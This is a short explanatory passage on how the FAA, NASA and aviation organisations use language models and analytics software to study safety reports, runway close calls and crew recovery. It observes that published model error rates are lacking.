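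The FAA is spending nearly $4 million on Palantir's Foundry software to analyse hundreds of thousands of records for ways to reduce close calls on runways, according to The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026). The agency's earlier research, *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024), used language models to extract events from written reports.

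*Uncovering Resilient Behavior* (2025), a NASA research project, proposed running Llama 3.1 over more than 250,000 ASRS narratives to find examples of crews recovering from trouble. This is a good use for a model because experts could not practically read that many. A researcher loses a few minutes on a false example, and the project does not depend on finding every case.

Participants at the Brussels forum reported that organisations across aviation already use AI for safety reporting and incident analysis. However, none of these documents describes an airline that changed a maintenance task because of a language model's analysis and then published the model's error rates and the share of errors that reviewers caught. Those figures would help others judge how much checking is enough.
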